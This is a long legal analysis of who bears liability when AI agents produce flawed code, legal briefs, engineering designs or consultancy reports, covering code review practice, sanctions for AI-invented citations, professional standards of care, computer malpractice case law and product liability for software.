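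Both sides can cite published guidance. The *Secure Software Development Framework* (2022), from the US standards agency NIST, leaves each organisation to decide whether people, automated tools or both should examine its code. That supports a firm that replaced some human review with good tools, but not one that used neither. Vercel says the compliance frameworks that business customers often expect suppliers to follow require a consistent process for approving changes, but not specifically manual review by a colleague. Such guidance is voluntary, so neither following it nor departing from it settles whether a firm took reasonable care.

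A vendor's instructions may be more specific. When Anthropic released an automated security reviewer, it told customers that such checks "should complement, not replace" manual review, according to Bloomberg Law. A deployer that relied on the tool alone would have to explain why it ignored that warning. The warning may not be decisive, since vendors write such warnings with their own liability in mind, and the advice can go out of date quickly as the tools improve.

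Warnings and surveys also bear on foreseeability. A 2026 survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, found that 96% of more than 1,100 developers doubted the reliability of AI-written code, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly. Mark Geistfeld of the American Law Institute told Ballard Spahr that a firm's safety obligations follow from the general kind of risk it can foresee, even if it can't foresee exactly what an AI system will do. For the scheduling company, that risk is a patient taking the wrong dose, whatever bug causes it.

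Geistfeld also thinks public disclosure could raise the standard over time. California and New York require the largest AI developers to publish some of their safety measures, and Geistfeld would like liability rules to build on those disclosures and encourage a "race to the top". The two statutes don't cover ordinary deployers, but voluntary accounts such as Vercel's and Meta's could have a similar effect, because courts could learn from them what sorting changes by risk involves and roughly what it costs.

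### The defence that no firm can read everything

A firm's best general defence is that agents now produce more code than people can read. Osmani argues in *Agentic Code Review* that review used to keep up because experienced engineers could read code faster than junior ones could write it, and that this is no longer true. At Meta, changes per developer rose 51% in a year, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review. Houck (2026) argues in *What are code reviews even for?* that asking developers to review more is unsustainable, partly because they want to spend only about 7% of their time on it.

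A stronger version of the defence is that trying to read everything would make software less safe. Tired reviewers approve changes they have barely looked at, and reviewing a colour change takes time away from reviewing a medication reminder. At Vercel, before the experiment, people approved more than half of all changes without a comment and 18% of changes in under five minutes. Rachel Laycock (2026), in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, suggests that the industry has been using code review to solve the wrong problems. A person who has to approve hundreds of changes may also become what *AI Agents Under EU Law* calls a "liability sponge", someone blamed for failures they had no realistic chance of preventing.

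All of this is a good answer to the claim that the firm should have read every line, but a poor one to the claim that it should have read this particular change. The scheduling company could have spent half an hour on the reminder function without clearing its whole queue, by reviewing that function before less dangerous work.

The firm also chose how much to release. It did not have to merge everything its agents wrote, and the company in He and colleagues' study had ordered its engineers to double their output. Osmani's rule is to give agents only as much autonomy as people can easily and reliably verify. In the Hand formula, the burden of precaution is then the cost of another reviewer or of releasing some changes later, whichever is lower. A haulage company that buys more lorries than its mechanics can inspect cannot use the shortage of mechanics to excuse a brake failure, because it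 could have hired more mechanics or left some lorries parked.

Delay can harm outsiders too. If attackers are already exploiting a security flaw, a company that spends a week carefully reviewing the repair may expose its customers to more danger than one that tests it briefly and releases it the same day. Courts should count that danger as part of the burden of review. The scheduling company has no such excuse, because the clinics could have kept their old reminder times for another day while somebody read the code.

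## What must a licensed professional check before signing AI-made work?

A software company can largely decide which of its agents' changes a person should read, but lawyers, engineers and surveyors have less choice. The courts and professional bodies that regulate them expect a named person to take responsibility for each piece of work, even if that person produced none of it.

### Signing other people's work

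Professionals signed other people's work long before AI. In 1981 two walkways collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. Jack Gillum, whose seal was on the structural drawings, had left much of the engineering work to a colleague, Daniel Duncan. The steel fabricator had then changed how the walkways hung from the roof, which doubled the load on a critical connection. The engineers argued that fabricators customarily designed such connections, but Missouri's licensing board revoked both engineers' licences, and a state appeals court upheld the decision in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects* (1988).

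Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has a similar effect on American lawyers. By signing a brief, a lawyer certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, as far as the lawyer can tell after a reasonable inquiry. The Supreme Court held in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment* (1989) that the signer cannot delegate this duty.

Signing work makes it very hard to argue that it was somebody else's job, though a signature doesn't prove that the signer was careless. Punishing the signer doesn't compensate the client. To be compensated, a client who loses a case because of a bad brief has to sue for malpractice (negligence judged by the standard of a competent member of the profession) and show that a competent brief would have led to a better result.

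### What lawyers must check

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) was the first well-known case about AI-made legal work. Steven Schwartz, one of the plaintiff's lawyers, asked ChatGPT for precedents and used six that it had invented. Schwartz was not admitted to that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. LoDuca had not read any of the cases. The airline's lawyers could not find them, and when the judge demanded copies, LoDuca filed extracts that ChatGPT had also made up.

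Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing wrong with using a reliable AI tool. He based his finding of bad faith on "acts of conscious avoidance" and misleading statements to the court, according to Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data. Like the programmer in the clinic case, LoDuca passed on work unread, although software developers may not count as professionals in the same sense.

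In July 2024, the American Bar Association advised lawyers in Formal Opinion 512 to understand the limits of the generative AI (GAI) tools they use and to check the output. The amount of checking "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". Lawyers must review the citations and analysis in anything they file with a court. But a lawyer using a tool to summarise a large set of contracts need not read every contract after comparing the summaries with a sample of the originals and finding them accurate. The opinion is advisory, though most states base their conduct rules on the Association's model.

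Some American courts have added their own rules. One federal magistrate judge in Pennsylvania requires anyone who used generative AI to name the tool, identify the passages it produced and certify every citation. Florida has changed its court rules to require filings to include verification that the authorities exist and are accurately cited, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered a certification rule but decided against it.

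The leading English ruling is the High Court's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025), which dealt with two cases. In Ayinde, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a homelessness claim against a London council. In Al-Haroun, 18 of 45 citations were to cases that did not exist, and the solicitor had taken the research from the client, who had used AI. The court referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators. Hausfeld's *Fake it 'til you… get referred to the SRA* reports that the solicitor in Al-Haroun did not face contempt proceedings.

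The UK High Court judges said that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. Legal IT Insider's *UK High Court issues guidance on baseline expectations for practitioners using GenAI* notes that the duty also covers lawyers who rely on research that someone else did with AI. A solicitor must therefore check a client's AI-assisted research before relying on it, and a partner must do the same with a trainee's. The judges also expect the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take "practical and effective measures" to make sure their lawyers comply.

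Judges could also require lawyers to declare their use of AI. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts in England and Wales, consulted on this in February 2026. In *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), its working group proposed no new rule for pleadings or written arguments, provided that each document names the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it. The group worried that also naming the AI tool might suggest that responsibility had shifted to it.

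The group proposed stricter rules for evidence. Lawyers would have to declare that they had not used AI to generate, strengthen or even rephrase a trial witness's statement, and expert witnesses would have to explain how they had used it. Stricter rules make sense for evidence because a lawyer can look up a precedent but not a witness's memory. Most respondents agreed that legal drafting needs no new rules, according to Weightmans (2026), a law firm that took part. The Council planned to publish its final report by the end of the year.

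### Have sanctions reduced the errors?

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on content invented by AI. It held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). By October 2026 it held 2,203, of which 1,264 dated from that year (Demir, *Commit or Abstain?*, 2026). These figures imply that Charlotin added more than 200 older decisions during 2026, so some of the growth comes from better searching.

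Most American entries involve people without lawyers, but Vaquill AI counted 587 that involve a lawyer: 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from roughly the first nine months of 2026. Only 116 of the 587 record a professional sanction, since the database also includes warnings. Where the court ordered a payment, the median was $3,000. The largest total was $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. According to Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions*, only $15,500 of that was a penalty, and the rest was the other side's legal fees. The court also dismissed the claims.

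Judges have been imposing harsher penalties than fines. In June 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe, a federal judge in Mississippi removed all four lawyers, on both sides, from a dispute over legal fees and barred two of them from the district's courts for two years. The same month, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended two immigration lawyers for six months. They had repeatedly denied using AI, and the court indicated that an early admission and apology might have led to a lighter penalty.

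Candour also helped in a Delaware case described in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Three lawyers had broken the conduct rules, but the judge fined only two of them $3,000. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. Receiving the brief late was evidently no defence to the breach.

None of this shows that sanctions have made lawyers more careful. Pfefferkorn observes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. The rising number of filings with invented citations doesn't show that sanctions have failed, either. Far more lawyers now use AI, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings go to court, so the share with invented citations could be falling. Garner points out in *Bryan Garner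 on the discipline of getting caught* that no bar survey tracks how carefully lawyers check their citations, and compares the sanctions to speed cameras, which make drivers careful only while they keep catching people.

Better models have not removed the need to check. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models. The share of invented citations fell from around 25% for the earliest to 1.23% for a model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. The latest models may do better. But the newer models in the study also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, so a lawyer would have more to check.

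Lawyers may also be replacing obvious errors with subtler ones. In 933 of the matters in Charlotin's database, someone cited a real authority for something it does not support. Looking up the case's name will not reveal that mistake, so the lawyer has to read the decision. Lawyers were making errors of this kind well before AI, and Garner expects these errors to survive longest.

Software can do part of this checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in extracts from real briefs and asked an agent running GPT-5 to find them. It found 84.4% of the errors but only 52.8% of the wrong page references, and its scores imply that more than half of its warnings were false alarms. Demir tested whether models would report that none of the legal rulings on offer matched a citation. Six ordinary text-generating models, mostly small and cheap, chose a wrong ruling in 38% to 86% of such cases. The best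 of them produced half as many wrong citations when its answers were accepted only if a second type of model agreed. A lawyer could sensibly use such a check to decide what to read first, but it would not satisfy the judges in Ayinde, who require a comparison with the source.

### Responsible charge in engineering

The rule for American engineers is stricter. They may seal a design only if they were in "responsible charge" of it, which state licensing laws typically define as direct control and personal supervision of the work. The National Society of Professional Engineers says this means taking part from conception to completion, and either making the engineering decisions or directing the people who make them. Reviewing finished drawings is not enough. One test in Florida's rules is whether the engineer can answer questions about the decisions in enough detail to leave little doubt that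 the engineer understood them.

A lawyer can make an AI-written brief fit to file by checking it thoroughly first, but an engineer who asks an agent for a complete footbridge design and checks it afterwards may never have been in responsible charge, however good the check. To be confident of meeting that requirement, the engineer would have to set the loads and safety margins, choose between the possible structures, know where the software is unreliable and verify the critical calculations independently.

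The Society's Board of Ethical Review applied the rule to AI in 2024, in a case about an "Engineer A" who used AI to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and to draft plans for changes to a client's water infrastructure. The engineer checked the report's main facts against journal articles but only skimmed the plans, which had inconsistent dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required. The Board did not object to the use of AI in itself. It found that the engineer had checked the report properly but had acted unethically by putting the client's private information into the tool without permission. It also found that the engineer had not kept responsible charge of the plans, because the AI's output had replaced engineering judgment.

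It's less clear how the rule applies to an engineer who guides an agent carefully but doesn't see every choice it makes. Engineers have relied on structural analysis software for decades without losing responsible charge, but that software calculates the forces in a design the engineer has already chosen, whereas an agent may also choose the design. A senior engineer doesn't see every choice a junior engineer makes either, but can ask the junior why a beam is where it is and expect the real reason. An agent's explanation may not describe how it arrived at the design.

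### Surveyors and consultants

The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors, whose members value property and inspect buildings, has a standard called *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Surveying Practice*. It has bound members and regulated firms since 9 March 2026 and applies where AI materially affects the service. A firm must keep a register of the AI systems it uses, assess their risks and tell clients in writing beforehand when it will use them. A surveyor must decide whether each output is reliable enough to use and record the reasons. If a system produces too many outputs to assess individually, as when a lender wants thousands of flats valued, the firm can check random samples at regular intervals instead.

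The written record makes this standard demanding, because a surveyor who only glanced at a valuation will struggle to explain why it was reliable. Sampling is harder to defend when errors are rare and serious. If one valuation in 500 is badly wrong, a random sample of 50 has only about a 10% chance of including a bad one, so the firm would also need to check unusual buildings individually.

Management consultants usually have no professional licence or seal. In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the department published the report in July 2025, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October Deloitte issued a corrected version,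 which disclosed that the firm had used a GPT-4o model. It also agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee, reportedly about A$98,000.

The department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. Rudge replied that nobody could trust recommendations that rested on such analysis. If the department was right, the invented references caused it no further loss, so it would have had little to claim in negligence. Its strongest claim was as a customer, that it had not received the careful work it paid for. No court ruled on the refund, so it is evidence of what Deloitte was willing to pay to settle an embarrassing dispute with a large client. It doesn't establish what a consultant must check.

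### A responsible body of opinion

When a client sues a professional in England, the court starts from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam broke both hips during electroconvulsive therapy at a hospital that gave patients no muscle relaxant and did not hold them down. Doctors disagreed about both precautions. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent for following a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, even if other doctors disagree. The hospital won, and courts have since applied the test to other professions.

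Under Bolam, a defendant could win by finding respectable colleagues who did the same thing. The House of Lords limited this defence in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a case about a two-year-old boy who suffered brain damage after a doctor failed to come when called. The Lords held that the colleagues' opinion must also withstand logical analysis, so they must have weighed the risks against the benefits. The Lords expected judges to reject expert medical opinion only rarely. The boy's family lost the case.

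*Bolitho* matters if a profession starts routinely signing AI's work unread. The Lords relied partly on *Edward Wong Finance v Johnson Stokes & Master* (1984), in which solicitors in Hong Kong had handed over a lender's money before receiving the property documents, as almost every solicitor there did. The court still found them negligent because the risk of fraud was obvious and easily avoided. A lawyer who says that nobody checks citations any more would be in the same position, since looking up a case takes a few minutes. An architect who did not repeat every calculation in a validated energy model would have a much better defence.

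The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce applied these principles to AI in its July 2026 legal statement. A professional who does not oversee an AI system's output is "likely to be found negligent", according to the passage quoted in Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI*. Mandagere lists other ways lawyers could breach their duty, such as using a tool they do not understand, not testing it for the task, or failing to tell a client that AI will assess the client's chances of winning, though telling the client does not excuse careless work.

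The taskforce thinks that professionals may also be negligent for failing to use AI. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* gives the taskforce's three examples: a radiologist who does not use an affordable system that is extremely good at finding tumours, an auditor who does not use AI to look for fraud in more transactions than people could examine, and a solicitor who does not suggest an AI tool to a client with a mass of documents to review. In each case the court would ask what a competent member of the same profession would have done at the time, and the answer will change as the tools improve.

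### When the tool is more accurate than the professional

A professional can easily meet both the duty to use AI and the duty to oversee it while people are more accurate than the tool, because the professional can use it and correct its mistakes. This becomes harder once the tool makes fewer mistakes than the person checking it. In a hypothetical example, a radiologist reviews 1,000 scans that an AI system has already read, and catches half of the system's errors but wrongly overrules 4% of its correct readings.

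| In 1,000 scans | Weaker system | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the system | 100 | 50 |
| Errors the radiologist corrects | 50 | 25 |
| Correct readings the radiologist overrules | 36 | 38 |
| Errors that remain after review | 86 | 63 |

Review improves the weaker system's results but worsens those of the better one. With these figures, review stops helping once the system's error rate falls below about 7.4%. A radiologist who keeps overruling the better system is exercising oversight in the ordinary sense, but more patients would get the right diagnosis without it.

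Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) accepts that the two duties may be hard to reconcile but expects the Bolam test to remain central. A radiologist who followed the system and one who overruled it could then both avoid liability, if responsible colleagues would support each decision for logical reasons. This protects careful professionals while opinion is divided, but patients may have no claim against a radiologist whose reasonable decision to trust the system harms them.

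Oversight would work better if the radiologist could overrule the system only for a specific reason, such as an old surgical scar that it tends to mistake for a tumour, while the hospital regularly tested the system's accuracy on scans with known results. English litigators already do roughly this when they search a client's files for documents that the other side is entitled to see. The Civil Justice Council notes that people test and validate the software but can leave the final selection to it, and knows of no dispute over this that has needed a court to intervene. However, the parties to a lawsuit usually cooperate over such searches, and each has lawyers who can object to the method. A patient can't inspect a hospital's validation tests, so a court should want stronger evidence that they were adequate.

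Checking citations is worthwhile even if the AI gets only one in 1,000 wrong. A lawyer who looks up a case will almost never conclude that a real one is invented, so the check removes errors and adds almost none. In matters of judgment, however, the reviewer can also be wrong, so overruling a highly accurate system can introduce errors. *Legal statement on liability for AI harms* (Hughes-Williams and Brain, 2026) reports that Sir Geoffrey Vos, who chairs the taskforce, tells lawyers to keep a clear audit trail of their checking. Clyde & Co similarly advise clinicians to record what they asked a chatbot and why they agreed with its answer. A radiologist who disagrees with a highly accurate system has at least as much reason to record why.

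## Are software developers held to a professional standard?

American courts judge doctors, lawyers and engineers by the standards of their professions, but they have mostly refused to treat software developers the same way. Developers can still be liable for ordinary negligence when their carelessness injures someone. Professional status would change how a court judged the merging of unread code in the clinic case, what evidence the claimants needed and whether the clinic could recover its lost revenue.

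### What turns on the answer

Customary practice matters much more in malpractice cases than in ordinary negligence cases, the law professor Bryan Choi explains in *Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics*, a 2021 column in the magazine Communications of the ACM. A home inspector who followed the industry's standard checklist can still lose if the jury finds the checklist inadequate, but a doctor who followed a practice that other doctors accept should win even if the jury disagrees with the practice.

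A professional standard therefore demands special skill but can also protect the defendant. If competent developers commonly merged agents' code once the automated tests had passed, the scheduling company could rely on that custom. Jurors couldn't reject the custom on the ground that the whole industry had lagged behind, as Hand did in the tug owners' case. This protection may be weakening even for doctors. Medical Economics (2025) reports that in May 2024 the American Law Institute approved a restatement of medical malpractice law that moves away from strict reliance on custom and towards reasonable care.

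A malpractice claimant ordinarily needs an expert to explain what competent practitioners do and how the defendant fell short. Other software claims can also fail without expert evidence. Musser's *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (2025), a note in the New York University Law Review, cites a South Carolina case in which a baby monitor's alarm failed before a child died, and the claimants lost because their expert evidence on the software was inadequate. But a jury may need little expert help to judge a company that released a change to its medication reminders that nobody had read.

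The main advantage of a malpractice claim for the clinic is that it could recover more money. Malpractice is an exception to the economic loss rule, which otherwise tends to limit the clinic to claims under its contract. The clinic might also avoid a contractual cap on damages. According to *Computer Malpractice* (1996) by Kaner, a lawyer and certified quality engineer, courts may enforce such caps in simple negligence cases but reject them in malpractice suits.

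### How American courts have ruled

Courts began refusing to hold software developers to a professional standard with *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), in a federal court in New Jersey. Chatlos, which made equipment for telecommunications cables, acquired a computer on the advice of an NCR salesman. NCR promised that the machine would perform six functions and be running within six months. Four of the functions never worked. When the inventory program deleted the record of one part from a section of the disk, it also deleted the records of the other parts stored there.

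Chatlos won its contract claim but lost its claim for "computer malpractice". In a footnote that Kaner reproduces, the court said that an activity does not carry greater liability just because it is "technically complex and important to the business community". It found no sound precedent for the malpractice claim and declined to create a new tort.

An Indiana appeals court was more receptive in *Data Processing Services v. L.H. Smith Oil* (1986). An oil company had hired a programming firm to build an accounting system, and the system did not work properly. The judges compared the oil company to a client seeking a lawyer's advice or a patient seeking treatment, because it was paying for the programmers' skill. They held that people who present themselves as skilled impliedly promise the skill and diligence of well-informed members of their trade. The firm had broken that promise because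 it lacked the necessary expertise and knew it. The ruling concerned an implied term of a contract, however, so it gives little support to a malpractice claim in tort.

In *Diversified Graphics v. Groves* (1989), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a negligence award based on a professional standard. A clothing manufacturer had asked the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney to find it a "turnkey" computer system, one its staff could use with little training. The system it got was difficult to operate and did not meet its needs. The court held the firm to a professional standard because the client had hired it for its superior knowledge of computer systems. Jurors could draw that standard partly from the firm's own guidelines, which incorporated rules from the accountants' professional body. They put the loss at $150,000 but blamed the client for 45% of it, so the award was $82,500.

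The Eighth Circuit remarked that a breach of a professional standard is harder to prove than ordinary carelessness. Kaner thinks it is easier, because professional standards are higher and better documented. Either view is plausible, depending on how much the profession has written down. The accountants had detailed rules for consulting work, but a claimant would find much less agreement about how to review an agent's code.

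The fullest refusal to hold computer consultants to a professional standard came in *Hospital Computer Systems v. Staten Island Hospital* (1992). The hospital was paying more than $20,000 a month for a custom billing system with many defects. A federal judge in New Jersey predicted that New York's courts would not recognise its malpractice claim, because computer consultants did not meet the state's definition of a profession. New York's highest court had defined a profession by its extensive training, licensing, strict code of ethics, disciplinary system and duty to put social responsibility before profit. The judge reasoned that these higher standards lead clients to trust professionals more than ordinary businesses. The malpractice claim failed, but the hospital could continue to sue in contract.

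The judge declined to follow *Diversified Graphics*, treating it as a case about accountants. That distinction is only partly convincing, because the Eighth Circuit relied on the firm's knowledge of computers. But according to Kaner, a New York court also rejected a similar claim against the same accounting firm in 1992 and held that being the client's accountant made no difference.

Later courts have mostly refused to recognise computer malpractice too. In *Rosenblatt & Co. v. Davidge Data Systems*, a New York appeals court repeated that the state does not recognise malpractice by computer consultants. Another New York court dismissed a malpractice claim against project managers in *CBH Medical v. Merit Systems*, because the state does not require them to have a licence or extensive formal education. Primerus' *IT/Computer Malpractice* describes a law firm that said it had lost clients after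 engineers at the website company Findlaw broke its email link. The firm's malpractice claim failed because Minnesota's courts had never recognised such a claim.

Developers can still be sued for negligence despite these refusals. In *Invacare v. Sperry*, as Kaner describes it, the court accepted that computer malpractice did not exist but allowed a customer's ordinary negligence claim, which alleged that no reasonable person would have recommended the computer system the customer had leased. The injured patient in the clinic case can likewise sue without showing that programming is a profession.

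### Do the reasons for refusal still hold?

American states generally do not require a licence to write software. The national council that sets engineering exams offered one in software engineering from 2013 but dropped it in 2019, after only 81 candidates had taken it. The Association for Computing Machinery has a code of ethics, which it revised in 1992 and 2018, but breaking it does not bar a programmer from working.

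Choi argues that courts are using the wrong test. He traces the list of professional traits to early twentieth-century sociologists, who studied medicine, law and the clergy and defined a profession by what they had in common. The Staten Island judge's point about trust is harder to dismiss. A licensed practitioner's client knows that somebody has checked the practitioner's competence, while a clinic buying scheduling software has no such assurance. But the clinic still has to trust its supplier, because it usually can't see the code and couldn't judge it if it did. Since clients already have less protection without a licence, its absence is a poor reason to reduce their protection further.

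A more practical objection is that developers, though they agree on a good deal, may not agree on enough for an expert to describe their customs. Few would defend releasing a product with a password that customers cannot change, and Musser points to the many guidelines, certifications and textbooks on software security. But developers disagree about whether people should read agents' code, as the contrast between Anthropic and StrongDM shows. An expert could testify confidently that an agent should not be able to delete a firm's only backup, but equally competent experts might disagree about whether a person must read every change.

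Some critics add that software work is too varied to have one standard. Choi replies that medicine is varied too, and that courts can compare practitioners with others in the same field. The scheduling company should be compared with developers of health software, who have more reason than game developers to worry about a duplicated reminder. Agents complicate this answer because one programmer can now use them to produce a payment system, a database and a phone app in the same week without specializing in any of them.

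Another difficulty, according to Musser, is that malpractice liability ordinarily falls on individuals, but most developers are salaried employees. Choi thinks malpractice insurance could help. Musser doubts it, because a single flaw can harm every customer at once and even very large companies struggle to insure against such losses.

### Choi's case for judging the builders

In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) wants courts to focus on the people who design, test and maintain AI systems. He objects that regulating a model by its computing power, or suing over a product's unsafe features, lets engineers distance themselves from the harm. He focuses mainly on people who build AI models, but notes that the same approach would hold users responsible for using them carelessly. In the clinic case, that approach would keep attention on the programmer who released the code without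 reading it.

Focusing on people leaves open what they should have done. Choi reports that long efforts to define "reasonable" software development have produced rival factions and little evidence that any approach is safer than another. The US government's voluntary framework for AI risk leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to "human judgment" and states that experts lack consensus on how to measure the risks. In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Choi again finds little agreement about what AI developers' duties should require. He sees some hope because commercial AI developers are few and use similar methods. People who use coding agents are a much larger and more varied group, so that hope does not extend to them.

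Choi would let custom set the standard until practice settles. His 2021 column gives three conditions for treating an occupation this way. Bad outcomes must be inevitable, they must result from real uncertainty in the field, and the work must be vital to society even when it is likely to go wrong. Barbers fail the first condition because they rarely injure anyone. Plumbers fail the second because they largely agree on how to avoid a flood, and tiger keepers fail the third. Choi thinks software developers meet all three, since even carefully tested programs contain undetected errors that look obvious once found.

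Choi argues that a customary care standard would have two benefits. Experts would have to explain their industry's customs in court, where everyone could learn from them, and judges could still impose liability for obviously unacceptable practices. But customary care also accepts minority schools of thought, as it does with alternative medicine. If courts accepted StrongDM's approach as a legitimate school, a firm that followed it could avoid liability even if most developers thought its methods reckless.

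Choi's reasons justify deference to professional judgment, so they apply only where somebody exercised such judgment. A company could claim that deference if it had run hundreds of reminder scenarios and concluded that reading the code would add little. If a programmer merged the change because the queue was long, the uncertainty of software engineering had nothing to do with the decision and would not justify deferring to it.

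Sharma (2025) proposes a statute to make AI engineering a profession. Engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products, and they would set their field's technical and ethical standards and police themselves. Choi does not think professional status requires a licence. He accepts that licensing could keep out people who make shoddy models, but warns that it would also shrink the workforce.

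### Should only customers be able to sue?

Musser would use the malpractice model to decide who can sue. Most American proposals for software liability cover only vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers can exploit. Musser points out that this could make a company liable after a sophisticated state-backed attack while excusing CrowdStrike, whose faulty update involved no attacker. Such proposals would also exclude the clinic's outage and the erased photographs, because neither involved an attacker.

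Under Musser's alternative, developers would owe a duty over any kind of software flaw, but only to people in "near-privity", meaning those who have a contract with the developer or a relationship very close to one. Musser argues that clients can sue professionals such as lawyers for financial loss because a lawyer can promise careful work but not victory, and the client usually can't tell whether the work was careful. Similarly, a developer can't promise software without bugs, and customers seldom see the code. Standard-form contracts don't solve the problem, because suppliers disclaim liability and customers have little chance to negotiate.

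Limiting claims to customers would also reduce the risk that one mistake bankrupts a company, though Musser concedes that a supplier with millions of customers could still face ruinous claims. Programmers who give their code away would owe no such duty, because they have no customers. A few people who aren't customers could sue if the developer knew that a limited group would rely on the work. Musser suggests that custom software written for one client might qualify, and cites a claim by law graduates over faulty software that a state agency used to report bar exam results.

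| In the clinic case | Present American law | Musser's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Usually limited to its contract | Could sue the scheduling company in negligence for lost revenue |
| Injured patient | Can sue in ordinary negligence | Probably no change |
| Owner of the photographs | Uncertain | Little help without a contract or something close to one |
| Scheduling company | Protected by its contract and the economic loss rule | Loses much of that protection, but could bring its own claim against the toolmaker |
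| Toolmaker | Protected in the same way | Owes a duty to the scheduling company, but probably not to the clinic |

The clinic would gain most, although it would have to pay an expert and show that the company fell below professional custom. The injured patient's position depends on how courts read the proposal. Musser writes broadly that developers should owe duties only to those in near-privity, which would exclude a patient who uses a free app. But the reasons for the limit concern financial loss, and Musser accepts the general duty not to injure people physically. A legislature that adopted the proposal should state explicitly that the limit does not apply to physical injury.

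The best objection to limiting the duty comes from the patient whose photographs the app erased, who would have no remedy. Musser replies that any limit on duty leaves some victims without a remedy, and that suits by business customers can still deter carelessness. The point about deterrence works reasonably well for a data breach, where the business customer's own costs are often far larger than any one consumer's. It works less well here, because the clinic has no loss of its own to sue over.

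### When the person in charge cannot read the code

Coding agents let people with no software training release software. Suppose the clinic's office manager, who has never written a program, asks an agent for a reminder app and gives it to patients. No reported decision seems to address such a case, but older rules suggest an answer.

Inexperience is not usually an excuse. Choi notes that courts hold newly licensed teenagers and racing drivers to the same standard on the road, and says hobbyists and paid experts who build AI models should also be held to a single standard. In England, the Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent driver in *Nettleship v Weston* (1971). But the standard also depends on the task. In *Wells v Cooper* (1958), a householder had fitted a door handle that came off in a visitor's hand, and the visitor fell. The same court applied the standard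 of a reasonably competent amateur carpenter and found the householder not liable.

The manager would face a stricter standard after claiming to be a developer. The Indiana court's reasoning about the programming firm applies to anyone who sells an agent's code as skilled work, because the customer relies on expertise the seller doesn't have. Kaner adds that people who give legal or medical advice can face malpractice claims even if they aren't lawyers or doctors. Using a tool doesn't necessarily change this. Kaner describes a case in which a court held that a non-lawyer had engaged in unauthorised legal practice by using a computer program to print legal forms and helping clients fill them in.

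A manager who claimed no special skill could still be negligent for taking on the job. Under the American Law Institute's older Restatement, an act may be negligent if the person doing it lacks the competence that a reasonable person would have realised was needed to do it safely. A web page for the staff party does not require a programmer, but an app that tells patients when to take their medicine probably does, and a careful manager would know that without understanding the code.

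The manager might answer that the agent supplied the missing skill. That argument is already reasonable for work that can do little harm, and it will become stronger as agents improve. But for the medication app, the manager would need some evidence that this particular program was safe, and isn't trained to judge the agent's assurances.

Telling an untrained person to read the code would achieve almost nothing. The manager could test the reminders on a spare phone and might notice two alerts for one dose, but would probably miss the clean-up step unless the phone held photographs and someone checked them afterwards. Reasonable care would therefore mean paying a competent developer to examine the app, or not giving it to patients. The manager also should not receive the deference that Choi would give to developers, because the manager had no professional judgment to exercise.

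## When does product liability cover defective software?

Unlike negligence and malpractice, product liability can apply even when the people who released a defective product worked carefully. Suppose the programmer in the clinic case had spent an hour reading the reminder change and still missed the bug. The injured patient would probably lose a negligence claim, because the programmer had taken reasonable care. The patient could still win a product liability claim, because an app that sends two reminders for one dose is defective however carefully someone reviewed the change.

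This helps the patient only where the law treats software as a product and the test for a defect does not depend on how careful the company was. American, European and English law differ on both points.

### What counts as a defect

American law divides defects into three kinds. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, like a bottle that leaves the factory cracked. It has a design defect if the design itself is unsafe, as when a carmaker puts the fuel tank where a rear collision will rupture it. It has a warning defect if it lacks instructions or warnings that would have made it reasonably safe, as when a painkiller's label does not mention alcohol.

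Liability for a manufacturing defect is strict, so the seller pays however careful it was. Liability for a design defect is less strict. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement on product liability, the claimant must normally show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. The court then weighs what the alternative would have cost and whether it would have made the product less useful. Some limit like this is hard to avoid, because a manufacturer can always make a design safer by spending more or making the product less useful, for example by limiting a car to 20 miles an hour.

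California law is more favorable to claimants. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), they can win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. If they instead show that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

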